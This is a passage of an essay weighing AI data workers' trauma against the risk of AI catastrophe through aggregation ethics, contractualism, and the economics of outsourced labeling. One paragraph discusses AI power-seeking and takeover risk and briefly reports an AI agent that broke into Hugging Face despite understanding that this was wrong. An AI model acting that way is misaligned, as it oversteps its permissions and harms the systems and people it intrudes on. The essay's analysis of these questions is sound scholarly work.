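Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that Taurek misunderstands David's permission. David may save himself because the life at stake is his own. I may save my own arm and let a stranger die, but that doesn't entitle me to save one stranger's arm and let another die. Parfit also answers the objection that nobody feels the sum of suffering. He points out that fifty headaches spread over one person's life involve more suffering than one headache, even though the person never feels them all at once. If suffering can be summed across different times, it is hard to see why it can't be summed across different people. On his view, we save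 the larger group because we care equally about everyone in it: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

I find Parfit more convincing about David's permission than about the sum. Fifty headaches in one life are all suffered by the same person, unlike fifty headaches in fifty lives. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is Effective Altruism fundamentally flawed?* bases its whole case on that difference. It proposes tossing a coin to decide whether a $10 donation should spare Bob a painful disease or spare both Amy and Susie an equally painful one. When one person would suffer more than the others, it proposes giving that person better odds, in proportion to the difference, regardless of how many people are on each side.

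### Limited aggregation

Most people want to avoid both always adding up harms and never doing so. Tomlin illustrates this with two choices. In the first, we can save either one person from death or a larger group from paralysis. In the second, the larger group faces only a mild headache. Many people think that enough cases of paralysis would outweigh the death, but that no number of headaches would. Limited aggregation fits both judgments. It treats each individual's moral demand for help or protection as a claim, and allows claims to be added up only when each is serious enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Frances Kamm, an early defender, expressed the idea as a "Principle of Irrelevant Utilities", which holds that some gains and losses are too small to count when someone else has far more at stake.

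Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a precise version, which Tomlin sets out roughly as follows:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when a rescuer can't satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off the person would otherwise be.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
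5. The rescuer should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

The rationale is that an outsider can sympathize with someone who puts avoiding their own paralysis ahead of saving a stranger's life, but not with someone who puts avoiding a headache first.

The view faces problems when there are more than two groups. In Tomlin's example, ten severe impairments outweigh one death, ten mild impairments outweigh one severe one, and a mild impairment is irrelevant to a death. A rescuer should then help ten people with severe impairments over one dying person, and a hundred people with mild impairments over those ten, but the dying person over the hundred, so the rankings form a circle. Adding an option can also change the choice between the existing ones. A rescuer who can help either the hundred or the ten should help the hundred. If it also becomes possible to save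 the dying person, the mild claims no longer count and the rescuer should help the ten, even though the rescuer does not choose the new option.

Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve has no good answer to the circle. Tomlin is less troubled by it, since "ought to be chosen over" may not be a relation that has to put options in a consistent order. That may be fine for a rescuer making a single decision, but it is awkward for an organization that publishes a ranked list of the world's problems, because no problem in a circle ranks above all the others in it.

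Tomlin's own objection concerns groups whose members face different harms. In the earlier case, the rescuer should help ten people with severe impairments rather than one dying person. Suppose ten people with mild impairments are added to each side. If the rescuer compares each claim with the strongest claim on the opposite side, the ten added to the dying person's side count, because they are compared with people facing severe impairments, while the ten added to the other side don't, because they are compared with someone facing death. Adding identical groups to both sides could therefore reverse the decision.

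The rescuer could instead compare every claim with the strongest one on either side, but this has an equally strange result. Two hundred mild impairments outweigh ten severe ones, so the rescuer helps the larger group. If a dying person joins that group, the mild claims become irrelevant, and the choice is between one death and ten severe impairments. The ten severe impairments outweigh the one death, so the larger group loses its rescue because someone with more at stake joined it.

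Both problems matter here because real causes mix severe and lesser harms. Data work involves trauma, milder distress and lost pay, and an AI catastrophe would kill some people and injure others. In *The relevance view*, Mann defends limited aggregation against Tomlin's criticisms, and a thesis by Mann (2026) develops it further, so the debate is far from settled.

### A worker's trauma against small conveniences

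Suppose it is certain that a moderator will lose one QALY to lasting trauma, and that the moderator's work will spare each of 100 million AI users an annoyance as bad as losing one minute of healthy life. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the users gain about 190 QALYs in total. Under full aggregation, their gain outweighs the moderator's loss by about 190 to 1.

Scanlon's one-by-one comparison favors the moderator, because no user's objection is nearly as strong as hers. Limited aggregation gives the same answer, since a minute's annoyance is too minor to count against lasting trauma. Taurek would give no weight to the number of users, and he would spare the person who stands to lose more if the gap between the two losses were large enough. Giving priority to the worse off also favors the moderator, but enough users would outweigh her.

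The objection is strong against at least one part of the 80,000 Hours rubric. The income column can give a 15-cent gain for each of 2 billion people the same score as the data workers' lost health. Anyone persuaded by the Transmitter Room should doubt that such small sums, however many people receive them, can match the trauma of a million workers.

In actual moderation, a filter that blocks descriptions of child abuse may protect some users from serious harm, so those users have serious claims too. Companies also seldom have to choose between trauma and convenience. If $1,000 of counseling would prevent the trauma, 100 million users could cover it for a thousandth of a cent each, and full aggregation would favor paying. The objection changes the answer only when the harm can't be prevented so cheaply without losing the benefit.

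### The same trauma against many deaths

Now replace the annoyances with a million certain deaths.

| View | Trauma against small conveniences for millions | Trauma against a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Help the users, if there are enough of them | Prevent the deaths |
| Priority to the worse off | Help the worker, unless the users are extremely numerous | Prevent the deaths |
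| Scanlon's one-by-one comparison | Help the worker | Prevent the deaths |
| Limited aggregation | Help the worker, however many users there are | Prevent the deaths |
| Taurek | Probably help the worker | Either is probably permissible |

Scanlon's method gives the same result with one person instead of a million, because someone who would die has a stronger objection than the moderator. The claims would be equal only if the moderator faced something as bad as death, and Scanlon would then let numbers break the tie.

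Taurek is the exception. He thinks a bystander may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, so he would presumably also allow a donor to prevent lasting trauma instead of a death, or a million deaths. But he gives no reason why the donor should put the worker first, and few people who care about data workers would want to defend allowing that choice.

Limited aggregation can favor data workers over a smaller disaster. If trauma counts as a severe impairment, then at Tomlin's rate of ten severe impairments to one death, a million traumatized workers outweigh a disaster that kills fewer than 100,000 people. But this result depends on adding up the workers' claims, so a critic who rejects all aggregation can't appeal to the number of data workers.

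If the catastrophe were extinction, the moderators would die in it too. Each would then have a claim against trauma and a normally stronger claim against being killed. Respect for the moderator as a separate person can hardly require a donor to act on the weaker claim.

So critics overreach when they say that ranking extinction above data work sacrifices the few to the many, as leaving Jones in the transmitter room does. The mistake is easy to make when harms are given only as totals, since 190 QALYs could stand for 100 million annoyances or for about four people who each lose 50 years. The objection gives a reason to consider what each person stands to lose, and in a catastrophe each person could lose their life. The victims' claims may be weaker because real catastrophes are uncertain and many of the possible victims are not yet born. The next section discusses both points.

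### Gabriel's charges against effective altruism

In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, Gabriel makes a broader complaint about a "thick" version of effective altruism, which measures good mainly as welfare and tries to maximize the total. He acknowledges that not every effective altruist holds this view. He argues that it gives no independent weight to equality, urgent need, or rights that resist aggregation, and he offers an example for each.

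In the equality case, a donor can split money between two villages or give it all to one, which would do slightly more good overall. The thick version favors giving it all to one village, though it seems unfair that the other should get nothing. In the urgency case, a donor can help either literate men in cities, who would benefit most, or illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who need help most. In the rights case, campaigners want money to push for safety laws in a country where dangerous factories have lifted many people out of poverty but killed some of their workers. The laws would save lives but reduce the number of jobs. Gabriel believes most effective altruists would refuse to fund the campaign, following William MacAskill's argument that poor people are better off with sweatshops than without them. He offers no survey to support this prediction.

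The factory case is closest to data work, where better conditions might also mean fewer contracts. Gabriel argues that workers shouldn't have to be maimed or killed so that other people can earn wages. The urgency case supports data workers less than it seems to. The labelers in Nairobi could read English and lived in a capital city, so in some ways they resemble the men in Gabriel's example more than the widows. Trauma may still put some of them among the worst off, but a donor who gives priority to urgent need would have to check whether it does.

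Gabriel suggests using equality and urgency as tie-breakers when welfare estimates are too close to call. This would not change the ranking when the estimates differ a thousandfold, but on the assumptions most favorable to data work, the two causes came close enough for a tie-breaker to decide between them.

In *Justice-Related Objections to Effective Altruism*, Danaher (2016) thinks effective altruists can answer these objections in several ways. They can deny that equality matters in itself, as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, or count respect for rights as part of the good they try to maximize, an idea Danaher takes from Amartya Sen. They can also say that such values bind governments and not private donors, though Danaher doubts this works when some private donors have power comparable to a state's. He finds the justice objections the least interesting objections to effective altruism,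 because the movement can always amend its moral theory. The harder question for him is whether it could do so and still measure results usefully.

### Whether only adding up respects each person

Chappell (2025) argues in *Separate people have independent value* that the people who fail to take persons seriously are those who refuse to aggregate. If someone who wants fudge and chocolate loses interest in one after getting the other, they really just wanted something sweet. Independent desires add up, so someone who has two would rather satisfy both than only one. Caring about people should work the same way, so anyone who cares about five people separately will be more upset if all five die than if one does.

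Chappell compares Aggregating Amy, who has a separate desire for each person to flourish, with Generic Jim, who wants only that the worst-off person, whoever that is, be less badly off. Jim stops caring about one person's suffering as soon as he finds somebody who suffers more. Chappell thinks Amy is obviously the better person, and that she is the one who respects the separateness of persons in the literal sense. Philosophers also use the phrase for the claim that no number of small harms outweighs a large one, which Chappell considers false. They also use it for the claim that trade-offs between people are harder to justify than trade-offs within a life, which Chappell sees no strong reason to accept.

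The argument works well against Jim, but few critics of cause prioritization are like him. A defender of limited aggregation can care about every viewer of the match and every user of a chatbot. Chappell would answer that if Jones's pain reduces a viewer's weight to zero, the viewer no longer matters independently. But one can care about someone's disappointment without accepting it as a reason to leave another person in agony. Parfit raised this possibility in 1978, noting that the urgency of moral claims might not always match the badness of outcomes. Someone who accepts this distinction can agree with Amy that a million headaches are worse than one and still save the dying person.

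Refusing to add up harms creates other problems. A strict rule of helping the worst off would have us give a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth before preventing a nuclear war that would leave that person unharmed. Parfit also argues against the milder principle that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. If a community of just over a million people applied this principle once for each member, everyone would gain a year. If they gave the extra minute to everyone else each time instead, everyone would gain about two years, so following the principle leaves everyone worse off.

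Chappell and Meissner try to extend this to a single choice. They argue that an extra minute for everyone is worth as much the first time as the millionth, so if the minutes are better than the year over the whole series, they are better each time. A critic can accept that the minutes do more good and still object on behalf of the person who goes without the year. Nobody in Parfit's community has grounds to complain about the minutes, because everyone takes a turn on both sides. Moderators and users don't take turns, since the moderator has the trauma and most people who enjoy the cleaner chatbot will never do the job.

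Defenders of aggregation can also argue that the intuition about Jones is unreliable because people can't grasp large numbers, as the study of oil-soaked birds suggested. This is a fair concern about any example involving millions of people, but it isn't enough to refute Scanlon. He ignores the size of the audience because each viewer loses only fifteen minutes, and that reason doesn't depend on how well anyone can picture the audience.

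## Identifiable present victims against small chances of catastrophe

The comparison between a moderator's trauma and a million deaths assumed that the deaths were certain. AI safety work never comes with that certainty. It slightly lowers everyone's risk and will probably save nobody, while counseling helps a particular person who is suffering now. Critics of the ranking think this difference favors the moderator. Their best argument comes from Scanlon's contractualism, on which our actions must be justifiable to each individual. But the argument weakens as the change in risk grows, and it has some strange implications.

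### Whose claims count, and when

Identified victims are known people who face a harm, while statistical victims are an expected number of people whose identities nobody knows. The economist Thomas Schelling made the contrast famous in 1968, when he observed that the public would mail in many small donations to pay for one girl's operation but would barely notice if worse hospitals caused a few more preventable deaths.

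Data workers include both identified and statistical victims. The four people Perrigo interviewed are identified. The people who will start labeling violent text next year are statistical, because nobody knows yet who they are or which of them the work will hurt. A fund that pays for therapy helps the identified victims, while a campaign for safer contracts mostly helps the statistical ones.

When the outcome is uncertain, a claim can be measured either ex ante or ex post. An ex ante claim depends on a person's prospects beforehand, so its strength is the difference that help would make to that person's expected well-being. An ex post claim depends on what actually happens to people, whoever they turn out to be.

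In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, Curran (2022) uses a medical case to show how the ex ante and ex post strengths of people's claims can differ. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five available doses of a drug. Five healthy people need one dose each as a vaccine, and exactly one of them will otherwise catch the disease and die. Ex ante, Bernard's claim is about five times as strong as anyone else's, since each of the others has a one-in-five chance of dying. Ex post, somebody dies either way, so Bernard's claim and the claim of the person who would catch the disease are equal. If there were only a 60% chance that one of the five would fall ill, that person's ex post claim would be 40% weaker.

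### Frick's vaccines and miners

The philosopher Johann Frick developed the ex ante version of contractualism. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example before criticizing it. In the example, a virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines.

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyzes one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
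- Vaccine 3 saves everyone except 1,000 children, and doctors know which ones.

Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, a life with one paralyzed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 then has an expected value of 8 for each child, and vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99. Any guardian who cared only about their own child would choose vaccine 2. Afterward we could tell the parents of the roughly 1,000 children who died that we had done what was best for their child, given what we knew, but we could not say that to the parents of the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 is certain to fail. An ex post contractualist has to reject vaccine 2 as well, because some child will almost certainly die and death is worse than a paralyzed leg.

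This is a serious problem for the ex post view, since nearly everything people do puts somebody at risk. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name, and that the rest would forbid all action if we applied them to ordinary risky conduct. Judging claims ex ante avoids this ban, because a tiny risk gives a person only a weak claim.

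Frick then turns to a choice between an identified victim and statistical ones. A miner is trapped and will die unless we pay for an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 future workers by cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, because no other worker has nearly as strong a claim. With 1,000 future workers, the safety measures would save 20 lives on average. Frick admits that his view "goes too far" in this case, and he would let the much greater loss of life override it. Rüger finds this ad hoc, because a theory adds little if its defenders turn to utilitarianism whenever it gives an unwelcome answer.

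Advocates for data workers have another reason to be wary of the ex ante view. Suppose a company offers 1,000 people a job that will traumatize 50 of them, and the wage is high enough that each applicant expects to gain. Ex ante, nobody has a complaint. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why people harmed by such risky but useful practices should be compensated. So the view that puts a traumatized worker ahead of AI risk could also excuse the employer.

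### From Amy to malaria nets

Rethink Priorities, a research organization that works on how to do the most good, applied ex ante contractualism to cause prioritization in *If Contractualism, Then AMF*. The initials stand for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. The post, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, asks what a donor who moved money from nets to existential risk could say to a poor parent whose child might die as a result. Its argument has three steps:

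1. We should prevent a few grave harms that are certain to happen rather than a much larger number of tiny ones, as in Scanlon's Transmitter Room.
2. The same goes for chances. We should remove a large chance of a harm for a few people rather than tiny chances of a similar harm for many.
3. Giving to the global poor cuts some people's chance of death by much more than work on existential risk cuts anyone's.

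So, other things equal, a contractualist donor should help the global poor.

The second step relies on a case in which Amy has a 0.5 chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 0.01 chance. We can remove Amy's risk or theirs, but not both. Helping Amy averts 0.5 expected deaths, and helping the others averts 2. The post concludes that we should probably help Amy, because her claim is 50 times as strong as any of theirs. It allows that small differences in risk may not matter, so we could help 1,000 people who each have a 0.49 chance of dying instead of one person with a 0.5 chance.

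Amy's case differs from the Transmitter Room because any of the 200 people could lose as much as she would. However many people miss fifteen minutes of football, none of them suffers anything like an electric shock. But if the 200 risks are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one person will die. Someone who refuses to let many small harms outweigh a large one could therefore still help the 200.

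The third step fits malaria nets less well than it fits counseling. Suppose a net costs $6 to buy and deliver, and nets save one life for every $3,000. Each net then lowers one person's chance of dying by 1 in 500. The post concedes that the reduction for each person may be fairly small. A worker already showing signs of trauma may gain far more from treatment, so on this theory the worker may even have a stronger claim than a child who needs a net.

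### Trauma against catastrophe in numbers

The figures in this example are again assumptions. Counseling would cut one worker's chance of severe trauma from 50% to 10%. For the same cost, a safety project would cut everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. Death is 20 times as bad as severe trauma.

If severe trauma counts as 1 and death as 20, the worker's claim is 0.4, because counseling cuts the worker's chance of trauma by 40 percentage points. Everyone else's claim is 0.002, because the safety project cuts their chance of death by 0.0001. The worker's claim is 200 times as strong, so a donor who satisfies the strongest individual claim pays for the counseling. Yet the safety project averts about 800,000 expected deaths among 8 billion people. If we added up claims, matching the project would take 40 million workers in the same position.

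| Cut in everyone's risk (percentage points) | Each person's claim | Expected deaths averted | Strongest individual claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 800,000 | The worker's |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 8 million | The worker's |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80 million | The worker's |
| 2 | 0.4 | 160 million | Equal |
| 5 | 1 | 400 million | Everyone else's |

The claims are equal at a cut of 2 percentage points. That figure falls to 0.4 points if death is 100 times as bad as trauma, and rises to 8 points if death is five times as bad.

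The third row is hard to accept because it puts one worker's counseling ahead of preventing 80 million expected deaths. Frick abandoned his own principle at 20. A critic who uses ex ante claims to argue against AI safety needs a similar limit, and any limit near Frick's would favor the safety project.

### Curran on tiny risks

Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that limited aggregation, which lets claims add up when they are serious enough, does not provide that limit. A philanthropist named Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, who each have a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve that chance, saving 50 lives in expectation.

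On Curran's test, a small claim is relevant only if the person who holds it could permissibly refuse to give it up for the sake of someone with more at stake. If Harry sees a child choking across a road, he would be wrong to refuse to cross because of a very small risk that a car will kill him. Curran concludes that tiny risks of death, like headaches, are irrelevant when someone else faces near-certain death, and that Arthur must therefore treat the ten patients.

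The test gives a less clear answer in the worker's case. Arthur's research lowers each person's risk by one in two million, the risk an American faces from a day or two of ordinary traffic. A cut of 0.01 percentage points is one in 10,000, or most of a year's traffic risk. Most people would probably say that nobody has to accept that much danger to spare a stranger a 40-point chance of trauma. If so, the small claims are relevant and can be added together across 8 billion people, and the safety project wins long before the cut reaches 2 points. The verdict under limited aggregation therefore depends heavily on whether a project cuts each person's risk by one in 10,000 or one in two million.

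Curran argues that looking at claims ex post would favour Arthur's research, with 50 deaths against ten, only if each person's risk were independent. An AI catastrophe would kill everyone in the country or nobody, so there is no outcome in which 50 people die. Each of the 100 million claims must also be discounted, because there is a 99.99995% chance that the research makes no difference. Arthur therefore can't justify letting the ten patients die by telling them that 50 others would have died otherwise.

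One way around this is to decide which claims are relevant before discounting them for probability. Every possible death would then count as a death, and the total would favor the research. Curran objects that this would also forbid a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant. A plane is extremely unlikely to fall on the islander, but an undiscounted death would outweigh any amount of convenience for passengers.

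Curran's reply is sound, but treating correlated and independent risks differently has an odd implication. Every member of the public has exactly the same chance of dying in both versions of Arthur's case, yet their claims get weaker if the worst outcome would also kill everyone they know. Curran does not insist that longtermism has to give way, and suspects that no theory can both protect individuals from large sums of trivial harms and let us act on catastrophic risks.

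### Why a government may decide differently

States often spend money to prevent unlikely disasters. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing a city of 10 million. An engineering project would protect the city, but it would mean leaving one patient, Donald, to die of a treatable illness. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation, and a government surely ought to undertake it. But the risk has the same all-or-nothing structure as an AI catastrophe, so contractualism seems to favor saving Donald instead.

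Curran responds by judging whole programs instead of single projects. A state that protects one such city will probably save nobody. If it protects 2,000 cities from independent eruptions, there is a 63% chance that at least one project will save a city, and the state can point to people it expects to rescue. Curran acknowledges two difficulties. First, a 63% or 70% chance of saving lives still isn't certainty, so these claims remain somewhat weaker than Donald's unless the theory allows some aggregation. Second, a useless project could gain approval by joining a program that is already justified.

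This defense works poorly for AI. Humanity can go extinct only once, so a program doesn't have thousands of independent catastrophes to prevent. If the total risk is 10%, even a program that removes all of it has only a 10% chance of saving anyone. A government could group AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the chance of saving someone would still be far from the near-certainty that Curran's argument requires.

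Her other suggestion fits AI better. City planners know that evacuation works. Their plans will probably save no one, but only because the volcano probably won't erupt. By contrast, nobody knows how to influence the far future reliably. Some AI safety work, such as a tested procedure for shutting down a data center, resembles evacuation planning. Speculative research on controlling systems that don't exist yet is more like trying to influence the far future. A contractualist government would therefore have more reason to pay for the shutdown procedure.

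The amount of money matters too. In the earlier example, the risk of extinction from AI was 10% and annual spending was $1 billion. If doubling that spending would solve 1% of the problem, a $1,000 donation lowers each person's risk by about one in a billion. The worker's claim is 20 million times as strong as anyone else's, so a donor who compares claims one by one should pay for counseling.

A government can spend far more, but the extra money helps only if the problem is tractable. If each doubling of spending solves 10% of the problem, two doublings would cut the risk by 2 percentage points for another $3 billion a year, which a large state could afford. If each doubling solves only 1%, the same cut would take 20 doublings, or about a million times the current budget. A government might still achieve that cut by law, for instance by banning the most dangerous systems, but the costs of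 a ban wouldn't appear in any research budget.

So a donor and a government can accept the same principle and fund different things. This creates a puzzle when donors act together, because the right choice depends on whether they decide separately or jointly, even though the same money buys the same protection. Suppose 300 people can each afford a project that cuts the risk by 0.01 points. Each of them, deciding alone, should help a worker. If they pool their money, they can cut the risk by 3 points, which gives everyone a claim of 0.6, so they should fund AI safety.

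Contractualists can reply that they judge principles for everyone in a given position rather than single acts. If all 300 donors followed a principle of ignoring AI risk, everyone would be 3 points less safe. This is a good reply, but it means a donor can't settle the matter by pointing out how little one donation achieves.

### People who may never exist

Future generations can give AI an overwhelming lead when we add up everyone's benefits. If we compare individual claims instead, they add very little.

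Rethink Priorities reaches this result by estimating how likely any particular future person is to exist. A man produces around 2 trillion sperm in his life and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so even if we know which couple will have a child, each possible child has about a 1 in 700 quadrillion chance of being born. A future person's ex ante claim shrinks in proportion to that chance, and shrinks further because the project only slightly lowers the risk of extinction. Rethink Priorities considers this treatment generous to future people, since many philosophers deny that they have any claims on us.

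This reasoning also implies that nobody has a strong claim against some harms that are certain to occur. Suppose a company buries poison that is certain to kill someone in 200 years. Each possible victim has almost no chance of being born, so nobody has more than a negligible claim against the burial. Ex post claims handle the case better, because they let us count the claim of whoever the poison kills.

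The non-identity problem is a further difficulty. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so a different policy would produce different people. Someone born into a damaged world can hardly complain about the policy that damaged it if they would never have existed without it and their life is worth living. Curran sets this problem aside and grants future people the same kinds of claims as the living. Even then, their claims are weak, because we can do little to change the prospects of anyone in the very far future.

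Extinction, unlike poisoned water, leaves no future victims, only people who never come into existence. Under a theory based on what we can justify to each person, it is therefore hard to find anyone on whose behalf to object. Many people think the loss of all future generations would be terrible, but the reason has to come from the value of humanity's future rather than from the claims of the people in it.

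### If the catastrophe comes soon

The strongest reply to the contractualist argument appeals only to people alive now. If an AI catastrophe could happen within years, its potential victims include the worker in the example, her children, and the poor parent to whom a donor is supposed to justify the decision. The donor could tell that parent that the decision was an attempt to keep the parent's other children alive.

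If the probability of extinction from AI is high enough, and a donor can reduce it enough, Rethink Priorities says "we should just concede" that reducing it beats helping the global poor even on contractualist grounds. It adds three caveats. The catastrophe has to be likely enough to affect people who already exist. Reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points, as in the worker's example, still gives each person only a small benefit. Experts also disagree enormously about the odds, so Rethink Priorities doubts that most people's views about the risk and about what they can do would favor working on AI.

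The total level of risk matters more here than it did in the formula of scale, neglectedness and tractability. With the figures above, a project must cut the risk by 2 percentage points to give each person a claim equal to the worker's. If the total risk is 1%, even removing it completely would give each person a claim of 0.2, half the worker's. If it is 5%, as in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, removing it completely would give each person a claim of 1, but a project would still have to remove two-fifths of the risk to match the worker's claim. The survey was also not limited to the next few years, and timing makes a large difference for people alive today.

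Some philosophers think the higher estimates rest on weak arguments. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power would help an AI system with many possible goals, but argues that this doesn't show the system would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money helps people with most of their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, how it would cure cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

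The distinction between finding power useful and seeking it no matter what is a good one, but the conversation with GPT-4o is poor evidence about today's agents. A model can give the right answer in a chat and still behave badly during a long task. The agent that broke into Hugging Face understood why break-ins are wrong and did it anyway, though this was nowhere near an attempt to take over the world. The incident makes smaller kinds of power-seeking more credible, but it doesn't help us estimate whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 10%.

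Possible outcomes worse than death could strengthen the case for AI safety. Rethink Priorities finds it plausible that someone whose chance of 50 years of torture we can cut from 0.0002 to 0.0001 has a stronger claim than someone whose chance of dying now we can cut from 0.2 to 0.1. The post resists applying this to AI systems that torture people, because the probability is so low that contractualists may ignore it. It would be hard to tell a child that we spent the money for her malaria net on such a remote danger. This reaction is natural, but it abandons the method used to calculate the worker's claim of 0.4, which multiplies the severity of a harm by its probability.

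### Is concern for identified victims a bias?

Psychologists have studied whether people favor identified victims for no good reason. *Explaining the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) tested four possible causes and found most support for the idea that people care about what share of a group they save. On this account, rescuing ten out of 50 moderators feels like more of an achievement than rescuing ten out of 8 billion people, but it is hard to see why the size of the group should matter to the ten who are rescued.

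Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, isolated identifiability more cleanly. They asked people to donate toward a house for a needy family. Some read that the charity had already chosen the family, and others that it would choose one later. Neither group learned anything else about the family, but people gave more when the charity had already chosen the family.

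The best-known experiments appeared in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic. In one, 159 participants who had earned $5 could give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. The statistics therefore seem to have weakened the effect of Rokia's story.

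Later work found a much smaller effect. Lee and Feeley's (2016) meta-analysis of 41 results found a correlation of only about 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated parts of the Rokia research with 1,004 people and found practically no effect. The donations were hypothetical, so the result doesn't rule out an effect with real money. But the evidence for dismissing concern for data workers as a well-established bias is weaker than the fame of the Rokia study suggests. Named workers have also described their trauma in the press for years, yet the grants for data workers are still tiny.

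Rüger uses the following case to test whether identifiability should matter. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thick glass will stop the bullets but leave the occupants permanently disfigured. On a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0, disfigurement leaves them at 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will spare her and let the other 25 be disfigured. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.52 if the villain shoots at the 25 boxes and 9.62 if he shoots at the weak one, so on the ex ante view we should let him shoot at the weak box and kill whoever is inside.

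Painting the boxes black doesn't change what anyone stands to lose, so it shouldn't decide whether someone dies. Rüger points out that Frick's argument for giving priority to identified people works only when the identified person also has the strongest claim. The trapped miner comes first because he faces certain death and the others face a 3% risk, whether or not anyone knows his name.

One could fix the problem by changing which probabilities count. Bastian Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes that we discount claims by objective risk instead of by risk estimated from what we know. On that view, the person in the weak box would presumably have a very strong claim, whether or not we can see inside. But the proposal makes AI harder to judge. A particular training method may already be certain to produce a dangerous system, or certain not to, without anyone knowing it.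 If so, everyone's claim to protection under this proposal could be extremely strong or close to zero, and a donor can't tell which.

A high chance of serious harm therefore strengthens a data worker's claim to protection, but being identifiable does not. If half of the people who label the most violent material develop severe trauma, a person who starts the job next year, whom no one can yet identify, has as strong a claim as someone who starts today.

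## Who pays and who gains when AI is made

The objection from unequal costs and benefits starts from the claim that making AI harms workers in the Global South while people elsewhere benefit. The evidence supports only part of this. The best-documented employer is Sama, the contractor whose staff in Nairobi labeled violent text for OpenAI. In a randomized trial there, training and a job referral raised young people's earnings by more than a third. A psychiatrist later diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya with serious mental illness, and their lawyers presented the diagnoses in a lawsuit against Meta and Sama.

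### From AI company to worker

AI companies rarely employ the people who label their data. They buy the work from outsourcing firms, which hire staff to work in offices, or from crowdwork platforms, where people do small tasks for a fee. *Kenya*, an article by SOMO, a Dutch organization that investigates multinational companies, describes both arrangements. It also reports a former moderator's accusation that Meta used outsourcing to distance itself from its responsibilities.

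The work often crosses several borders. The African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss nonprofit PersonalData.io traced it from 39 African countries. According to a summary by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, most of the subcontractors are in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and only four of the mapped outsourcing firms are in Africa. The firms' clients include Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. Sama has its headquarters in San Francisco, and much of the contractors' share of the revenue probably leaves Africa too.

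Outsiders rarely learn how a client's payment is divided, but Perrigo obtained the figures for the OpenAI project. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, or about 11% to 16% of that rate. Sama said the rate also covered its buildings, staff benefits, and the pay of supervisors and quality checkers. Outsiders can't calculate Sama's profit without seeing its accounts.

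OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Doubling the workers' take-home pay for those hours would have cost at most $32,000, plus tax. OpenAI could easily have afforded that, but it told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

Leila Janah, Sama's late founder, had a different reason for not paying much more. She argued that far higher wages would "distort local labor markets", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. A labeling firm that paid several times the going rate might draw teachers and nurses out of jobs that Kenya needs them to do. But this argument is about wages and doesn't justify saving money on counseling.

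Owners of labeling companies can gain far more than any labeler could earn in wages. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that had supplied training data to Google, Meta and OpenAI. The price is a poor measure of what the labelers' work was worth, because Meta also hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new AI unit.

Even content moderation, the most harmful kind of data work, benefits some people in Africa. In The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, Facebook moderators describe protecting children in their home communities from toxic posts and sparing families the sight of dead relatives online.

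### How many people do data work

Nobody has counted the world's data workers. The World Bank estimated in *Working Without Borders* (2023) that between 154 million and 435 million people do gig work online, but that range includes designers and programmers and leaves out office staff like Sama's. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany estimated in *How Many Online Workers Are There in the World?* (2021) that freelance platforms had about 163 million registered profiles, but that only about 14 million workers had ever obtained work there. About 3.3 million had completed ten projects or earned $1,000, and many of them did work other than labeling.

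Data workers are hard to count partly because it is unclear who qualifies. Someone who tagged photographs for one afternoon has done data work, but has little in common with a moderator who works nine-hour shifts. Confidentiality agreements also hide who works for whom.

The true number could therefore be ten times the million assumed in the earlier worked example, or several times smaller, which would change data work's scale score by up to 2 points.

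### A randomized trial of jobs at Sama

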